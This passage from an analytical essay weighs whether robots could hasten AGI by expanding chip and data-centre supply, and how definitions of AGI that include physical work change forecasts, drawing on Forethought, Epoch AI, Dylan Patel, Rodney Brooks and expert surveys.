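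Forethought estimates in its main text that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but concludes in its appendix that a few years is more likely than months or decades. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. But solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, which is a better guide to how fast an industry can grow under such demand.

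Robots should also get cheaper as factories gain experience. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the number of robots would grow eightfold in three years, eightfold again in the next 18 months, and eightfold again in the nine months after that. If the first three doublings took three years each, the first eightfold increase would take nine years. Whether the loop arrives before AGI therefore depends heavily on how quickly the earliest doublings happen, before experience has made robots cheap.

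The ultimate limits on robot growth are very distant. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought considers days or weeks a plausible minimum doubling time for robots. Energy would eventually stop the growth, but 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion robots if each needed as little power as a human body.

Other limits would apply much sooner. Regulation could slow the first stage, and so could workers who don't want to take instructions from an AI. Forethought also warns that its doubling times leave out the possibility that another kind of machine gets cheaper more slowly than robots. If nothing could replace that machine, it would delay everything else.

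### The machines that print chips

Chipmaking may depend on a machine of this kind. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel says the main limit on AI computing was once chip-packaging equipment, then power and data centres, and is now the factories that make processors and memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an article from his research firm, SemiAnalysis, makes the same case.

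Dylan Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the tightest limit on the supply of computing will be ASML, a Dutch company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines use light to print the finest patterns on a chip, and each costs $300 million to $400 million. ASML can make about 70 a year, and Patel thinks it will make only slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade.

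He calculates how much computing these machines can support. Data centres are usually measured by the power they draw, and a large one draws a gigawatt. Filling it with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

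75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Three and a half machines can therefore make about a gigawatt's worth of chips a year. With 700 machines in use by 2030, chipmakers could supply up to 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. Developers were adding only 20 or 30 gigawatts in 2026, so supply could grow severalfold without help from robots.

ASML can't easily build its machines faster. Some of its suppliers don't believe forecasts of demand, and the work is delicate. The optics company Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people making the mirrors, and parts that accelerate extremely fast have to line up to within about a nanometre. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months putting it back together. The scarce workers are specialists with years of training, and a humanoid robot that could lay bricks would be of little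 use to them.

Dylan Patel thinks power is easier to increase. Developers who can't get the most efficient gas turbines can use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Even if power cost twice as much, running an H100 chip would cost about $1.50 an hour instead of $1.40. Power does affect where developers build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that American companies favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulations. This also partly answers Collison's question, since a developer who can't get a permit in one state can try another.

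### How long construction takes

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long developers must wait between planning a project and using it.

| Project | Wait in years |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 |
| Very large data centre or power station | 2–3 |
| Major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

The figure for a new chip factory includes permits and other preparation. Dylan Patel puts construction alone at two to three years.

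Measurements of the largest data centres roughly agree with the table. Epoch AI gives 2.1 years as the typical time to build one that draws a gigawatt. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports a range of 1 to 3.6 years, although some of the dates used were still projections. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing has begun, so the figures leave out earlier planning.

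Elon Musk's company xAI ran the fastest project and had already finished a smaller data centre in 122 days. People can evidently save a lot of time without robots when they are in enough of a hurry.

Epoch AI also estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year of delay, because larger projects need new power stations and eventually new chip factories. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar data centre would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2030. Robots might shorten that five-year delay, though Epoch AI calls this possibility very speculative.

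### Where workers are scarce

Building data centres takes a lot of people. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak to build 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. At the same ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers.

Dylan Patel says that electricians' wages may double or triple without becoming the main bottleneck, but shortly afterwards he calls labour a "humongous constraint". He thinks robots might begin to help, but expects more help from factories in Asia that will ship whole rows of servers with the cables and cooling already attached. That would leave less work on site for robots to take over, though robots could work in those factories too.

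If robots finished every data centre three months early, chips held up for lack of a building would come into use up to three months sooner. But faster construction wouldn't produce more chips, so after that one-off gain, the supply of computing would grow no faster than the supply of chips. To speed up growth for years, robots would have to help make the chips.

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate in Asterisk whether robots could enlarge the supply of computing in time. Lee doubts that chip factories would run much faster without people, because he thinks their owners have already automated most of the routine work. It may be harder to replace what engineers in Taiwan know about the settings of a particular machine, since much of that knowledge isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the textbooks behind, it might take decades to restart the factories.

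Cotra answers that automation would help by allowing more factories, even if each one ran no faster. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make, so training AI to do the jobs that hold production back would be very profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also work out, by reading and experimenting, what the engineers know.

Lee and Cotra could both be right. But if the shortage is of expertise, an AI without a body could supply much of it by advising the people already in the factory. General AI would then add to the supply of computing before robots had added much.

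### An example with dates

The dates in this example are invented. Suppose robots can do most construction and factory work by 2029. If manufacturers then take three years to make enough of them, and the robots take two more to build data centres, the extra computing arrives in 2034.

Two years is about right for building a large data centre, but not for supplying its chips. If a new chip factory were also needed and took the usual four or five years to build, the extra computing would arrive in 2036 or 2037.

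The three years for scaling up could also be wrong. Lee expects the step from a working prototype to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired humanoids to take 10 to 20 years. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which are just boxes on wheels. They seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them, but six years later they hadn't. But the loop could start with far fewer than 100 million robots. If one robot replaced one worker, making the 400,000 robots needed to build 100 gigawatts would take about five years at the rate projected for 2026, and less if production grew.

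AGI may already exist by 2034. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 at the latest. His main reason is AI's success in mathematics. He thinks the persistence AI now shows on well-defined mathematical problems will be even more valuable in AI research, because AI companies want methods that work and don't much care about the theory behind them. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on such tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because it used AI.

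If he is right, the robots in the example are four years too late to help bring about cognitive AGI, however much computing they eventually provide.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. If AGI came in 2040, computing that arrived in 2034 would have six years to contribute to it.

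If robots raised the growth of the computing supply by half, measured in orders of magnitude, the current growth rate for newly sold AI chips would rise from 2.5 times a year to about four times. If AI progress sped up in proportion, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the remaining wait for general AI would shrink by a third.

| AGI without robots | Time saved if extra computing starts in 2034 | Time saved if it starts in 2037 |
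|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | None |
| 2036 | 8 months | None |
| 2040 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2050 | 5 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months |

These estimates of the time saved are probably too high, because after three years of the faster growth chipmakers would have to sell about four times as much computing as they would have without robots, which would take many more factories and EUV machines. Whatever the exact numbers, robots save no time if AGI comes before they do, and they save more the later AGI would otherwise have come.

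### Early robots and late AGI

The arrival dates of capable robots and AGI are probably linked, although the example treats them as independent. Robots are improving largely because general models are. If progress in general models slowed enough to delay AGI until 2050, capable robots would probably be delayed past 2029 too, and the loop would start later than in the table. If general models improved quickly enough to produce excellent robots by 2028, cognitive AGI might be only months away.

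Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive work first, partly because data on physical work is scarce. It also expects robots to spread more slowly than AI, since developers can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as they have trained it, while making millions of robots would take years even if someone perfected the design tomorrow. It thinks an industrial explosion would eventually give AI much more energy and computing, but only after AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

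So the loop matters most if robots become useful early while AGI stays far off. Erdil forecasts something close to this. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, but his median for full automation is 2040. He also doubts that AI could keep improving itself for long on a fixed supply of chips. If he is right, additional computing would be especially valuable in the 2030s.

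Even then, robots that can fold laundry would be far from able to run a chip factory. Erdil's date is also for full automation, which presumably includes physical work. AI might match people at everything they do on a computer some years before 2040, which would leave less time for robots to make cognitive AGI arrive sooner.

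## Whether physical work counts as part of general intelligence

Ege Erdil's 2040 date for AGI and Dwarkesh Patel's 2030 date refer to slightly different events, because only Erdil seems to count physical work such as plumbing. People who argue about whether robots bring AGI closer may also mean different things by AGI.

### Definitions in use

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition requires only "most" work, and most US output comes from industries that don't depend on physical labour, an AI could arguably meet it without doing any physical work. The answer might change if one counted hours of work instead of dollars, and OpenAI doesn't specify which it means.

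Other definitions are clearer about physical work. METR quotes a 1997 definition, written in the context of international security, under which people could use AGI in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that called for human intelligence. By contrast, Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023 based on non-physical tasks.

AI Impacts used a very demanding definition of "high-level machine intelligence" in its surveys of AI researchers. The wording, which goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), requires that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work such as surgery and house wiring. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider only what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

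Barnett (2020) set four tests for the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The AI must build a model Ferrari, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and hold a two-hour conversation with judges who try to catch it out. According to a copy of the question under the same title on Manifold, another forecasting site, one program must pass all four, so a chatbot paired with a separate robot controller wouldn't qualify. The model car is a strange test of manual work, since a system could pass without being able to do other physical tasks, such as changing a nappy.

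### The later of two dates

Suppose AI matches people at all computer work in year C and at all physical work in year D. Cognitive AGI arrives in year C. Full AGI needs both abilities, so it arrives in whichever year is later:

full AGI = max(C, D)

Suppose cognitive AGI arrives in 2030, but AI can't do physical work as well as people until 2036. Full AGI, which requires both, then arrives in 2036. If faster progress in robotics moves the date for physical work to 2033, full AGI comes three years sooner, but cognitive AGI still arrives in 2030. Two people could agree about all of these dates and still disagree about whether better robots bring AGI closer, because they disagree about whether AGI has to include physical work.

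Faster progress in robotics can bring full AGI forward only to 2030, because full AGI also requires thinking, which arrives that year. If the dates were reversed, with dexterity in 2030 and thinking in 2036, better robots would make no difference under either definition.

Nobody knows whether dexterity will be the last part of full AGI to arrive. Getting dexterity a month sooner brings full AGI forward by a month if dexterity comes last, and otherwise not at all, so a forecaster has to average over the two cases. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that dexterity comes last should expect full AGI to arrive about 24 days sooner.

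A bigger problem is that the model treats C and D as unrelated. An AI that could do all computer work could also do much of the research in robotics. Suppose it made robotics progress three times as fast from 2030. The remaining six years of work would then take two, and full AGI would arrive in 2032. With a three-year head start in robotics, only three years of work would remain in 2030. That work would take one year, and full AGI would arrive in 2031.

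| | Cognitive AGI | Full AGI if AI doesn't speed up robotics | Full AGI if AI triples the pace of robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics at the usual pace | 2030 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Robotics three years ahead | 2030 | 2033 | 2031 |

In the last column, full AGI arrives in year (2C + D)/3. Bringing C forward by a year brings full AGI forward by eight months, compared with four months for D. So even someone who insists that AGI includes manual work might hasten it more by improving general models than by improving robots. The tripling is an invented figure, though, and trials on real machines may not get that much faster just because an AI designs them. If AI only doubled the pace of robotics, bringing either date forward by a year would bring full AGI forward by six months.

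### How survey dates change with the wording

There is a little evidence that forecasters give later dates when a definition includes more physical work. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated until 2024) lists 20 surveys. The earliest median date for a 50% chance, 2035, came from interviews in 2011 and 2012 about AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which leaves out most manual work. But about half of the people interviewed worked on AGI, and they may have been optimistic about their own field.

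The largest effect of question wording on forecasts has little to do with physical work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called full automation of labour, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

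Both versions included physical work, and an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should have been close together. The gap between them was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think harder about difficult cases, including some physical ones.

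The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Researchers who named the year by which every task had a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for preset years, and their answers put the same milestone 34 years away.

If manual work were the main reason to expect AGI late, roboticists should give later dates than other AI researchers. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) compared 200 authors from leading AI conferences with 101 robotics experts. Both groups estimated when a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. For a 10% chance, the roboticists' date was slightly earlier, 2033 against 2035. Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of a news website, whose median date for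 a 50% chance was 2039.

Walsh took that definition from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose respondents had given a 50% date of around 2040 to 2050. Respondents to the two surveys therefore gave dates a decade or two apart under the same definition, which suggests that forecasts can depend as much on who answers as on what the definition includes. Walsh suspected that the dates differed because many of the earlier respondents had come from a conference on AGI.

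A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), left physical work out of its definition of AGI. To qualify, an AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median date was 2050. If the 20% chance that it would not is included, the overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

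| What AI must do | Physical work | Who answered | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical person | Some | AI experts, 2017 | 2061 |
| Most professions, as well as a typical person | Some | Robotics experts, 2017 | 2065 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | All | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | All | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
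| Nearly all non-physical work, at a high standard | None | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050, if by 2100 |
| Four tests, including the model car | One task | Metaculus, 2026 | 2030 |

The definition that excludes physical work has a later date than two of the definitions that include some. I wouldn't use any of these surveys to estimate how many years dexterity adds.

### What has happened since

Forecasters have underestimated progress on the computer side. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In spring 2026 the same panel expected that the best model at the end of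 the year would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

AI has progressed more slowly at physical work than at cognitive work. Researchers in the 2023 survey also considered when AI would be able to install the wiring in a house, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra still couldn't get a plug into a socket. If general AI has moved closer under a definition that excludes physical work, and has moved less under one that includes it, the choice of definition matters more now than it did in 2023.

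The Metaculus forecasts don't show this clearly. In February 2025, forecasters expected an AI to pass Barnett's four tests around the middle of 2030. That October they expected it in October 2033, and in 2026 the forecast was November 2030. Between the last two readings, the forecast for a companion question with easier tests and no physical task moved only from August 2027 to September 2027. The move from 2033 back to 2030 could mean that robots now look more promising, but it only returned the forecast to roughly where it was in early 2025.

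### Brooks on cars and hands

Rodney Brooks thought intelligence had to develop through a body, so for him physical skill counts as part of it. His 2019 argument that AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars uses the later-of-two-dates model, with driving in place of dexterity. He called driving "a very low bound". He predicted AGI for 2200 and soon wished he had picked 2300.

Driving is an odd example of physical work, because turning a steering wheel requires little dexterity. The hard part is seeing what is happening and judging what to do, so someone who defines AGI as covering only thinking could still expect it to drive.

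Whether AI can now drive depends partly on the definition. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that Waymo has a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and that he rides in them. But he doesn't consider them fully self-driving because, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, remote staff can tell a confused car to ignore a traffic light or turn the other way. During a power cut in December 2025, staff received more requests for confirmation from the cars than they could handle, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions across the city. Waymo replied that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Still, Brooks's objection is reasonable by the standard of "unaided machines" used in the AI Impacts surveys.

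Brooks (2026) is more pessimistic about hands. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He doesn't rule out big improvements before then, because robots are still far below even that level. He also expects dexterous hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and wrote "I hope!" beside the later date.

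In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match people at manual jobs, at lower cost, within decades. He says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real factory work, and the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Figure, Tesla and other makers of humanoids plan to train them on video of people at work. Video records how a hand moves but not how hard it presses or what it feels, so he thinks the robots will learn the wrong thing.

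Brooks isn't a neutral judge, since he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and complains that investors ask why he isn't building humanoids. Astra's trouble with the plug fits his argument about touch very well. Its 78% success rate on simulated tasks for robot hands is harder to reconcile with his claim, made before Astra came out, that learning had failed to speed up progress with such hands. But simulators model contact badly, and he was talking about hands that people can deploy.

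If Brooks's forecast for robot hands and Patel's forecast for AI thinking are both right, robotics will hold up full AGI from 2030 until well after 2036. So, at least for people who count manual work as part of general intelligence, faster progress in robotics would be most valuable if the most pessimistic robotics forecast is correct.

### What AI could do without hands

*Forecasting AGI*, a blog post from February 2025, said robot skill would probably be the last of Barnett's tests that an AI would pass. It also argued that an AI able to do all purely intellectual work might come first, and would transform the world without any robots. This is a good reason to leave the model car out of the definition, since the arrival of an AI that could do everything except build the car would be a much bigger event than its later success at building it.

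Some research, such as mathematics, needs no physical work, so faster thinking could speed up all of it. Much of the rest needs physical work only part of the time. A chemistry project might take nine months of reading, planning and analysis and three months in the laboratory. If AI did the desk work ten times as fast and people still did all the laboratory work, the project would take just under four months instead of twelve. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't get it below three months without faster laboratory work.

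The economy is harder to speed up. Brooks argues that technologies such as electricity and container shipping took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape it, and he expects the same of AI in offices. Software can also spread slowly, even though copies cost nothing. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, but by Brooks's account Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think this time is different.

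His examples are good reason to doubt that law firms and hospitals will reorganise around AI quickly. They are much weaker evidence about when AGI will exist, because most definitions of AGI concern what AI can do, not how many people use it. They also apply poorly to AI research, where the developer of a new model can use it in its own work without persuading any customers.

Physical work matters much more to someone who wants to know when AI could manage without people. An AI that had automated all office work would still depend on human electricians to keep its data centres running.
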